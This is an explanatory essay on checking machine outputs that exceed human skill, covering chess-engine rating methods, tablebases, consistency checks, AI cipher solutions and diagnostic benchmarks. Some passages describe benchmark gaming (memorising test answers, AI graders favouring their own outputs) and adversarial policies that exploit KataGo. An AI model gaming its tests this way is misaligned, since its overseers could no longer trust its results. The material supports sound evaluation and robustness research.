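# Verifying superhuman machine outputs: what chess, mathematics and protein science show, and what carries over to biology and cyber

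## What makes an answer checkable by people who could not have found it

For most of the history of computing, a competent person could check a machine's answer by doing the same task. An accountant could redo the sum, and a doctor could read the same scan. This stops working once the machine is better at the task than the person checking it. Chess players faced this problem first, and protein scientists and mathematicians faced it later in other forms. Each field found a way to check answers that its best people could not have produced. Governments and AI companies now face a similar problem when they try to measure how good AI systems are at breaking into computers, or at the kinds of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

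### The expert-judge problem

The usual way to measure an AI system is to compare it with experts, who either grade its answers or write their own beforehand so that a program can count the matches. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts label transactions as fraudulent or honest and the model's score is the share of labels it reproduces. This method can't show that a model is more accurate than the analysts. If the analysts are right about 70 transactions in 100, a model that is right about all 100 will score 70%, while a model that copies every one of their mistakes will score 100%.

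The limit of human grading can go unnoticed for a long time. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. The best of them, Mac Hack VI, could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded the programs' moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs about correctly. By the late 1990s the grades would have started to fail, because the move a grandmaster prefers is not always the move that wins. Ten years later they would have been worthless, because the programs were stronger than the graders, who could not have told whether an odd-looking move was a blunder or the best move on the board.

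Using another AI model to grade the answers doesn't solve the problem if grading takes the same skill as answering, because someone then has to check the grader. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time, slightly more than the humans agreed with each other (81%). But agreement with humans is a poor test of a grader when the humans can't reliably judge the answers themselves. The AI graders of that period also favored their own answers, GPT-4 with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. Those models are long out of date, and current ones may well judge better.

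### Verifiers, witnesses and certificates

In chess, mathematics and protein science, people have used verifiers to check answers they could not have found. A verifier is any procedure (a program, a game, an experiment) that accepts or rejects an answer without needing the skill that produced it. For example, finding the factors of 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2^67 − 1, takes a huge amount of work by hand. But anyone given 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 can multiply them on paper and compare the result. The verifier here is multiplication, and the ground truth is a fact of arithmetic. Ground truth means the fact that settles whether an answer is right regardless of anyone's opinion, such as whether it rained in the case of a weather forecast.

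"This number has a factor other than 1 and itself" is an existence claim, a claim that at least one thing of a kind exists. A single example, called a witness, proves it. Either factor of 2^67 − 1 is a witness, as is a sequence of chess moves that forces checkmate or an input that crashes a program. The witness proves the claim whether it was found through genius, luck or a process nobody can follow.

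An absence claim is a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists. Failed searches prove it only if they cover every case. One example is the claim that 2^67 − 1 has no factor below 1,000 except 1. Any other factor in that range would have a prime factor below 1,000. There are only 168 such primes, so dividing by each and getting a remainder every time proves the claim, but stopping after 167 would leave it unproven. Ruling out factors below 100 million the same way takes 5,761,455 divisions, which is easy for a computer but impractical by hand.

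Some answers come with a certificate, a record that lets a simple program confirm them. Suppose someone says that 1,234 and 567 have no common factor greater than 1. A checker could try every candidate, or the person could supply the numbers 37 and 17 and show that 37 × 567 − 17 × 1,234 = 1. Any common factor of 567 and 1,234 would have to divide the left side, so it would have to divide 1. The checker does two multiplications and a subtraction instead of searching, and does not need to know how to find 37 and 17.

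### A cipher with no surviving key

Most real answers are harder to check than a factorization. In September 2026 Carter Church, an engineer who had never broken a cipher, published a reading of an enciphered 1809 letter to Napoleon's general Marmont. The key had not survived. *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) describes a text of 1,300 cipher units with 155 distinct signs. Common letters have several interchangeable signs, so counting frequencies reveals little. The historian Daniel Tant had already worked out 33 letter values, enough to read 435 of the units. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did the rest in about six hours, working from one scanned page. It tried assignments of letters to signs and scored each resulting text by how closely its runs of three to five letters resembled French prose. Where a sign repeatedly disrupted otherwise good French, the model tested whether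 it stood for a whole word, and 29 signs did. It kept a proposed value only if it improved the French everywhere the sign occurred.

Church told Live Science (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*) that the solution is "mechanically testable", because a wrong key has essentially no chance of producing coherent text that also fits the history. A rough count supports this. If each of the 155 signs can stand for any of 26 letters, there are 26^155 keys, or about 10^219, and there are about 10^1839 strings of 1,300 letters. Assuming, generously, that four different letters could come next at each point in a readable French text, about 10^783 of those strings are readable, or one in 10^1056. If a wrong key yields an effectively random string, the expected number of wrong keys that yield readable French is 10^219 divided by 10^1056, or 10^−837. So a person who reads French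 but knows no codebreaking can run Church's published script, read the output, and conclude that the key is broadly right.

The count confirms the key only broadly, because it deals with keys that are wrong throughout. If a key has a single error, in a sign that occurs once or twice, the rest of the text is still correct, and in those one or two places a wrong reading can be as fluent as the right one. The historical record helps here because the search did not score for agreement with it. On 16 March 1809 Napoleon had ordered a letter in cipher telling Marmont where every French and allied army stood, and the deciphered text gives troop positions. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Church also spent some evenings going over the result and then consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers.

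The more freedom a solver has in producing a readable text, the less that text proves. *The Farnese letter* (Klee, 2026) describes a 1542 cipher in which some letters have one-digit codes and others have two-digit codes, with nothing to mark where a code ends. The digits 73 can mean *d*, or *n* followed by *m*. Even with the right key, a run of digits has several readings, and the solver picks one that looks like Italian. Some of the Italian may therefore be the solver's plausible guess rather than the writer's words, and Klee treats telling them apart as a separate problem from finding the key.

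The opposite extreme is a puzzle of 64 numbers from a 1653 book by Sir Thomas Urquhart, which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 solved in August 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) gives the rule. The first number in a line is the position of a word in the first of the book's 32 petitions, the second number is the position of a word in the second petition, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II in two lines of exactly 32 letters. The rule leaves almost nothing to adjust, though one position depends on counting a Latin phrase as a single word. By the same rough count as before, a rule chosen blindly would give 64 readable letters about once in 10^52 tries. Jaff had told the model to avoid ciphers that "could support many plausible answers", so the answer was checkable partly because of how the problem was chosen.

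A similar rule turns a longer Urquhart cipher of 285 numbers into readable verse, except for nine letters in the fifth line, CONERTHTO, which make no sense. A commenter under a blog post by Schneier (2026) reported checking that stretch against scans of a physical copy from 1652 and getting the same nine letters. This is decent evidence for the rule, though the commenter is anonymous, because someone inventing a reading is unlikely to have included nonsense that an outsider could then reproduce. The commenter also found that the page numbers in that copy are continuous, so a missing or duplicated page does not explain why the rule shifts by one page from position 159 on.

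### Diagnoses already on record

Medical diagnoses can be checked in hindsight, against what became known later. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests are worth their cost before the system commits to an answer. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the system was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

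People could grade the machine without being better at diagnosis than it was, because the cases were over and the diagnosis was on record. Someone still has to decide whether two differently worded answers name the same disease, which takes some medical knowledge, but far less than finding the disease does.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system identified the "expected diagnosis" in a simulation, and that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. The 83% means that the system's diagnosis matched the record in about 252 of the 304 cases. The other 52 or so count as errors, even if the record was wrong. Manheim gives the example of an AI system that finds a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. The system is marked wrong, and someone would have to check again a year later to learn that it was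 right. Journal cases are also cases that doctors eventually solved, so even a perfect score would not measure how well the system diagnoses diseases that medicine has so far missed.

박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that real hospitals send cases like these to specialists or teams, whereas the physicians in the study were internists and generalists. This is a fair objection to the 83-to-36 comparison with physicians, but it doesn't affect the score of 83, which depends only on the answer key.

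### Three fields in which machines overtook the judges

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, though Manheim puts the point at which programs became far better than the best humans about a decade later. Programs are now judged by the results of their games rather than by grandmasters' opinions. Huyen notes that it is easier to tell who won a game than how strong a particular move was. Programs play many games against each other, and the results are used to calculate Elo ratings, which measure playing strength and predict how a match between two players will go.

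*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts two mathematical results from 2026. In August, a model from Anthropic proved that more than 66% of a certain infinite set of points lie on the line where all of them would lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true; the best human result was about 42%. In September, about ten thousand agents running an OpenAI model showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. For both proofs, Lean replaced the referee's line-by-line reading. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks proofs written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. People still had to decide whether the formal statement in Lean was the one mathematicians cared about.

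Unlike chess and mathematics, protein science poses a problem that people were never good at solving by inspection. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the problem is to predict the shape from the order of the molecules. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them. Its predictions were checked against laboratory measurements in a recurring contest called CASP. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured or are about to measure but have not published, so they cannot look up the answers.

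### What to ask of any check

For each of these methods, we should ask what determines whether an answer passes, how much effort the check takes, exactly what claim passing supports, and what a producer could exploit to pass without being right.

The first answer is often less reliable than it looks. The rules of chess determine who won without anyone's judgment, but a recorded diagnosis is itself an earlier judgment, which is usually well supported but can be wrong.

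Whether anyone runs a check depends on how much time and effort it takes. The agents behind the fluid-flow proof worked for 88 hours, and putting the result into Lean and checking it took another 17. Without a program like Lean, checking can take longer than producing the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran agents on several areas of optimization theory and physical science, got many notes, drafts and proofs within weeks, and estimate that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend over a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

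People most often overclaim on the third question, as code shows. HumanEval, a set of programming problems that Huyen describes, includes a task to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The task comes with seven test cases, and a program that passes them all could still fail on other inputs. The score also depends on the number of attempts, because HumanEval counts a problem as solved if any one of *k* attempts passes. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will pass at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so its score can be reported as 10% or 65% depending on how many attempts it is allowed.

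A dishonest or over-trained producer could pass a test without being able to do the task. A program that stores the expected answers to the same seven tests passes them without comparing any numbers. A diagnostic model that was trained on the journal cases could recall the published diagnoses and score well with no diagnostic skill. The standard defense is to test on material the producer cannot have seen, such as fresh inputs for the program or cases published after the model's training ended. Factoring needs no such defense, because two numbers greater than 1 with the right product are a correct factorization even if they were copied.

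## Rating chess engines by playing them against each other

A chess game ends by checkmate, resignation, a player running out of time, or a draw under one of a few fixed rules, and a short program can recognize each of these. So someone who can't tell a good move from a bad one can still find out which of two chess engines (programs that choose moves) is stronger by having them play many games and counting the results.

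Game results reflect the quality of an engine's moves because each engine searches for the reply that is worst for its opponent. If a strong opponent refutes a strange sacrifice, the engine that made it usually loses. But games only reveal mistakes that some opponent can punish. Strong Go programs have had exploitable weaknesses that ordinary games did not reveal. Chess testers look for hidden errors with consistency checks and with tablebases, which are computed tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Contests between attackers and defenders in computer security also depend on the quality of the opponent.

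### Setting up a match

Testers first fix the hardware and the thinking time, because an engine on a faster computer examines more positions and plays better. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, uses two identical notebook computers and gives each engine one processor thread, 512 megabytes of working memory, and 30 minutes per game plus 5 seconds per move. A match of 3,000 games takes five days. The volunteers at CCRL, which publishes rating lists, own different computers, so they adjust the time limit instead. Each volunteer times an old version of the engine Stockfish on their own machine, then sets the limit to the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on one particular Intel processor.

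Testers also choose the opening positions. Stockfish's developers, whose engine is the strongest on the lists discussed below, say that the draw rate approaches 100% when two top engines of similar strength start from a balanced position. A match with almost all draws gives little evidence of which engine is better. They therefore start the games a few moves in, from positions where White has a clear advantage but not a certain win.

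The engines then play each opening twice, swapping colors between games. Without the swap, an engine that happened to get the better side more often would look stronger than it is. Even in ordinary chess, White scores about 54 to 56%, according to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025).

Many organizers stop a game once the result looks settled. In matches run by the testing site Next Chess Move (2026), an engine resigns when its own evaluation has put it at least six pawns behind for three moves in a row. The match program declares a draw if, after move 34, the evaluations stay within a twentieth of a pawn of equality for eight moves. These shortcuts bring the engines' own evaluations back into the result, so a position that both engines misjudge could get the wrong score. They are also common. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that only 19% of games ended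 in checkmate in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a 100-game match between the season's two best engines. Another 44% ended under the organizers' draw rule and 34% when a tablebase gave the result. Pohl avoids most of the problem by playing everything out except endings with five pieces, where a tablebase gives the exact result.

### From a score to a rating difference

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The total divided by the number of games is the score, *s*. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for human players, connects the score to a difference in rating. If one player is rated *D* points above another, that player's expected score is

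E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 400 points predicts a score of 10/11, or about 91%. To go from an observed score to a rating difference, solve the equation for *D*:

D = 400 log10(s / (1 − s)).

If an engine plays 1,000 games against another and wins 30%, draws 50% and loses 20%, its score is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The rating difference is then D = 400 log10(0.55/0.45), or about +35 Elo. Playing White in ordinary chess gives roughly the same advantage.

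Chance affects any match, so the estimate needs a margin of error. The variance of a single game's result is the average squared result minus the square of the average result, here (0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.25) − 0.55² = 0.1225, so the standard deviation is 0.35. Over 1,000 games, the standard error of the score is 0.35/√1000, or 0.011. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 0.528 to 0.572, which the formula converts to about +20 to +50 Elo.

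Draws make this interval narrower because a draw scores 0.5, close to the average of 0.55, while wins and losses are both far from it. If an engine reached the same 55% with 550 wins, 450 losses and no draws, its scores would have a standard deviation of almost 0.50 per game, and the interval would run from about +13 to +57.

But draws also narrow the rating gap between engines. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner took 19 of the 21 decisive games but scored only 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo.

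### Why testers count pairs

Unbalanced openings produce more wins, but many of those wins come from the opening. If White wins both games of a pair, each engine has one win and one loss, and the pair gives no evidence about which is better. A tester who treats the two games as unrelated will mistake the opening's effect for large random variation. Stockfish's public testing system, Fishtest, therefore analyzes whole pairs, which can have five results: 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* says this substantially reduces the testing needed.

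A change to Stockfish from February 28, 2026 shows how much pairing games reduces the margin of error. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) reproduces the record of the longer test of this change, in which the new version played 95,880 games against the old one. It won 24,537, lost 24,098 and drew 47,245, a score of 50.23%, or about +1.6 Elo. Treating the games as independent gives a standard deviation of 0.356 per game and a margin of ±1.6 Elo, so the gain is barely distinguishable from zero. But 26,880 of the 47,940 pairs ended 1–1, and only 117 ended with one version winning both games. The standard deviation calculated from the pairs is only 0.236 per game, which reduces the margin to ±1.0 Elo. Without pairing, the developers would have needed more than twice as many games to get a margin that small.

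### Deciding when to stop

With a fixed number of games, a tester wastes computing time on changes that are obviously good or bad and learns too little about the close ones. Checking the confidence interval after every game and stopping once it excludes zero is worse, because with enough checks a useless change will often seem to help at some point. Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which accounts for repeated checks.

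The test compares two hypotheses about how many points the change gains. For Stockfish, Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists gains of 0 and 2 points for games at a short time limit, and 0.5 and 2.5 points at a longer one. As results come in, the system divides their probability under the larger gain by their probability under the smaller, then takes the natural logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio starts at zero, rises when the new version does well and falls when it does badly. The test ends when the ratio reaches an upper or lower bound.

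The bounds depend on the error rates the testers will accept. Let α be the chance of passing a change whose true gain is the smaller figure, and β the chance of failing one whose true gain is the larger. The upper bound is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower bound is −ln((1 − α)/β). With both error rates at 5%, the bounds are ±ln 19, or about ±2.94, so the test stops when the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

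The February change shows the calculation. Fishtest states its hypotheses in "normalized Elo", which makes the expected length of a test independent of the draw rate and the openings. To get it, take the score above 50%, divide by the standard deviation per game and multiply by 347.4. For the February change that is 0.00229/0.236 × 347.4, or about 3.37. For hypotheses *a* and *b*, an observed gain *x* and *N* games, the log-likelihood ratio is approximately

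N(b − a)(2x − a − b) / (2 × 347.4²).

With a = 0.5, b = 2.5, x = 3.37 and N = 95,880, this gives 2.97. The recorded value was 2.96, just past the bound.

The test decides between two hypotheses but doesn't measure the gain precisely, as Hammer points out in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Stopping when the evidence looks good also tends to overstate the gain a little. Stockfish's developer guide, *Creating my first test*, tells contributors never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug early. A change has to pass at 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then again at 60 seconds plus 0.6. A change that adds nothing has a 5% chance of passing the first test and a smaller chance of passing the second, so it passes both less than once in 400 tries. Because the games run on volunteers' computers, Fishtest also checks for machines whose results differ too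 much from the rest.

Confirming a small improvement takes many games. The February change needed 89,472 short games and 95,880 long ones, about 185,000 in all. The number varies widely between changes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) records that one tuning change that month passed its two tests after 21,424 and 33,410 games. A simplification, tested only to check that it did no real harm, took 517,472 games in its short-game test alone, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026).

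In theory, a test between hypotheses two points apart takes about 160,000 games on average if the true gain equals one of them, and about 260,000 if it is halfway between. Michel shows in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference* that the expected number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the hypotheses. Developers of weaker engines can still find large improvements, so they often test 0 against 10 points, which takes about a twenty-fifth as many games.

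### What the ratings say about current engines

A rating list uses the results of matches among many engines to place them on one scale. CCRL normally plays 30 games between any two engines and tries not to pair engines that are about 400 or more points apart. In January, Pohl (2026, *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*) had each of 16 engines play 1,000 games against every other, for a total of 120,000 games. A development version of Stockfish came first with 3876 points, and the best engine from another team, Reckless, had 3822. The last of the 16 had 3667.

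Stockfish 19 came out on September 5, 2026. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost. On Pohl's list for November 2026, where the games are much longer, the gap between the two versions is 30 points. Stockfish 19 is rated 3905 there, and a development version from late October is rated 3914, with an error margin of 8 points either way.

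These numbers are not comparable with human ratings. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so every list needs a fixed point, and Pohl set Stockfish 19 to 3905. If the two scales did agree, a grandmaster rated 2800 would be expected to score 0.17% against Stockfish 19, or one draw in about 290 games. The Stockfish developers say that to place their engine on the human scale, a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

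The measured Elo gap also depends on whether testers score single games or pairs of games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports a September 2026 test in which a new Stockfish build played 500 games against Stockfish 15, from 2022. The new build won 223, lost 43 and drew 234, which makes it 131 Elo stronger. It won 182 of the 250 pairs and lost only 5, and counting each pair as a single win, draw or loss makes it 307 Elo stronger. Both figures are correct, so an Elo gap between two engines means little without the time limit, the openings and the scoring unit.

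Draw rates depend on the setup too. Of Pohl's 27,000 long games, 63.4% were draws, White won 36.4% and Black won 40 games. The draw rate was 49.5% in January's faster games among a wider range of engines. For TCEC finals, Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal* lists 81 draws in 100 games for a final in 2019 and 36 for the one that ended in April 2026. Engines became much stronger in those years, which would normally mean more draws, so the most likely explanation for the drop is that the organizers chose more lopsided openings.

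Stockfish won the 2026 final 59–41, with 41 wins and 23 losses. That is a lead of about 63 Elo, with a 95% interval from about +10 to +120 if the games are treated as independent. Analysing them in pairs would narrow the interval somewhat. A 100-game final is enough to award a title, but detecting the small improvements that Stockfish is built from takes about 100,000 games on Fishtest.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

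By these standards, the most famous computer chess match, Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov in May 1997, shows very little. Kasparov won the first game, resigned the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth. A year earlier he had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2.

If two equal players draw half their games, a given one of them will score at least 3½ out of 6 about 39% of the time. Even a machine 100 Elo weaker than Kasparov would do so roughly one time in ten. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6 against him, or 58%, and would have had to keep that up for about 65 games before a 95% interval excluded equal strength. One match was enough to prove that a computer could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, but not that Deep Blue was the better player.

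Kasparov complained about the match conditions. He had no recent Deep Blue games to study, while IBM's team could study his whole career and adjust the program between games. He also suspected that a person had helped the machine in the second game, where he resigned a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. IBM later published the machine's logs, but it declined a rematch and retired Deep Blue, so nobody could collect more games. Today, anyone who doubts a Stockfish result can download the program and run another ten thousand games.

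### AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2017–2018

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That is a lead of about 100 Elo, with an interval of roughly +68 to +134, so luck was not a plausible explanation. Critics objected to the setup. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, as it was designed to do. Stockfish also had no opening book and only one gigabyte of memory for 64 processor threads, and the version used was already a year old. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialized chips, and there was no agreed way to determine how much ordinary hardware would have been a fair match.

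DeepMind addressed most of the critics' objections in a paper in *Science* in December 2018. AlphaZero and Stockfish played 1,000 games with three hours each plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won further matches against a newer development version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from the opening positions of a TCEC final. Its lead in the main match was about 52 Elo, roughly half the earlier figure, so the critics were right that the conditions mattered, but the conditions did not explain the whole result.

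DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not repeat the matches. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the published method, and entered it in TCEC, where the organizers choose the hardware, time limits and openings. In the final that ended in February 2019, Stockfish beat Leela with 10 wins, 9 losses and 81 draws. Leela won two of the next three seasons. Stockfish has won every season since, starting with the one that ended in July 2020, and it adopted a neural network that August. The hardware question remains partly open because Leela needs graphics processors and Stockfish runs on CPUs. TCEC can publish what hardware each engine gets, but a different allocation could change the score.

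## Finding the errors that game results do not show

A highly rated engine can still get some moves and evaluations wrong, because an opponent that misjudges the same kind of position won't exploit the error. A fault that affects one position in ten thousand also barely changes a score averaged over thousands of games. To find such errors, people compare an engine's outputs with exact answers, check those outputs for contradictions, or build an opponent solely to beat the engine.

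### Exact answers from tablebases

With best play by both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines a blunder as a move that changes this result, for example by turning a won position into a drawn one. In most positions nobody can apply the definition, because neither people nor engines can work out the true result. When few pieces are left, tablebases give the true result, so the definition can be applied.

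A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every arrangement of the chosen pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move. If the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, the program marks the position as won. If the player can move, but only to positions the opponent wins, the program marks it as lost. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those positions first.

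"This position is a draw" is an absence claim, because it means neither side has a forced win. A tablebase proves it by covering every possible reply, so the builders can't leave any out. According to Lichess' *Op1*, a correct table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 eight-piece endings, since a pawn can become a rook, bishop or knight as well as a queen. A table that allowed promotion only to queens would need just 8, but some of its answers would be wrong.

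The existing tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and about 90 times as many with eight, so a complete eight-piece table is not expected soon. In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess published a partial one, covering positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until one side captures something, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position already in the tables. These positions make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games.

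The new table takes up 63 tebibytes, and a lookup in it can settle questions that took people decades. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, analysts needed about thirty years to establish that Black's only drawing move at move 66 was a bishop move into the corner. The new tables ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so some of the wins may not be achievable in a real game.

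Researchers can test an engine by giving it tablebase positions and counting its blunders. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) did this for Leela Chess Zero in endings with three and four pieces, both with search and with the neural network choosing moves alone. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish. Composed chess problems can be used in a similar way because their solutions are known. *Chess AI* (2021) used Plaskett's puzzle, a famous endgame study in which Leela missed the forced mate even after searching 60 million positions.

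An exact table can also show how much a winning record depends on the opponent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a neural network, with weights set by hand rather than by training, that plays king and rook against king. Perfect play forces mate within 16 moves from all 175,168 positions. Against one defender that always played an optimal move, the network checkmated from 61.79% of them. When tested against every possible defense, it could force mate from only 8.66%. In the 53% of positions that make up the difference, it won because the defender, whose moves were optimal against a perfect attacker, happened not to choose the ones this network couldn't handle.

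### Games with a complete solution

A few whole games have exact answers. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw with best play, and in 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced the same result for Othello. Neither had to work out the value of every position, because a program can prove that a player can at least draw by finding one good move for that player at each turn, as long as it covers every possible reply by the opponent. Schaeffer's team could therefore skip most of the roughly 5 × 10^20 positions in checkers. Their solution gives perfect play from the start, but not necessarily from positions that a perfect player would have avoided.

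*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested programs that learned by playing themselves, as AlphaZero did, on two games with exact solvers. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the program's moves were ones the solver rated best. All 60 test games contained at least one departure from the solver's choices, usually within the first few moves. The solver gives faster wins a higher score, so some of these departures may have been slower wins rather than real mistakes. But in a sample game the position changed repeatedly between won, drawn and lost.

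The other game was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. After the researchers added the solver's answers to the training, the program played 60 games on a 10-by-11 board without an error, but those games reached only some of the possible positions. On 35 random positions from the same board, it found a correct move in only 29.

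### Checking whether an engine contradicts itself

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value, whatever that value is. If an engine evaluates the two positions in a pair very differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong.

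They used four rules. Swapping White's and Black's pieces and mirroring their positions should not change the evaluation for the player to move. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either, provided there are no pawns or castling rights, since only those give the board a direction. When a player has only one legal move, playing it should leave the evaluation unchanged. Playing the engine's recommended move should leave it roughly unchanged, because the evaluation already assumes best play.

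The researchers ran Leela on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and on 200,000 random positions without pawns for the rotation test. Leela searched 400 positions before giving each evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its evaluations usually agreed closely, but they differed by more than 0.5 in about 0.09% of the rotation tests (about 180 positions), 0.03% of the recommended-move tests and 0.01% of the forced-move tests. Differences that large were even rarer when the colors were swapped. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move allowed White to force mate, and once it was played, Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%.

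A deliberate search found serious contradictions more often than random sampling did. A genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random positions, kept those on which Leela's evaluations differed most, and combined and altered them over 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, differences above 0.75 occurred in 0.01% of randomly chosen positions and in 0.08% to 0.2% of those the algorithm produced.

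The clearest evidence that ratings do not reveal this kind of fault comes from Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues tested one version that evaluated positions with a neural network and another that used older, handwritten rules. They made the two about equally strong in games by adjusting each one's search until it scored about 50% against their version of Leela, which took about 81,000 nodes for the neural network version and 4.1 million for the handwritten one. But swapping the colors changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the neural network version and only 1.4% for the handwritten one. The extra search probably explains most of this difference, because the handwritten version lost its advantage when limited to 81,000 nodes.

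A chess player objected online that Leela might not be superhuman at such low search depths. On the player's home computer, Leela found the winning move in both positions of one mirrored pair after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The researchers replied with a rough estimate that a 2021 version of Leela played at a human rating of about 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. The player then accepted that Leela was almost certainly superhuman at several hundred nodes.

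The critic's objection about search was still reasonable. As search increased from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the share of positions with recommended-move differences above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. If that trend continued to a million nodes, well beyond the tested range, there would be only one or two such failures per million positions. The published failure rates are therefore evidence about fast, superhuman play, but not about play at tournament time controls.

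An engine that evaluates every position as a draw would pass all these tests, because it never contradicts itself, but it would be useless. Passing one test also may not predict passing another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases. Telling it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but the rate at which it gave clearly different answers to reworded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

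### Opponents trained to beat one program

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used the network to predict KataGo's replies to its moves.

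The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, passed when it was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of these games, though its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. A rule against passing too early stopped this attack, and the attacker lost the next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of the program's search), a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the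 best humans. It still won 36 games out of 50 when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

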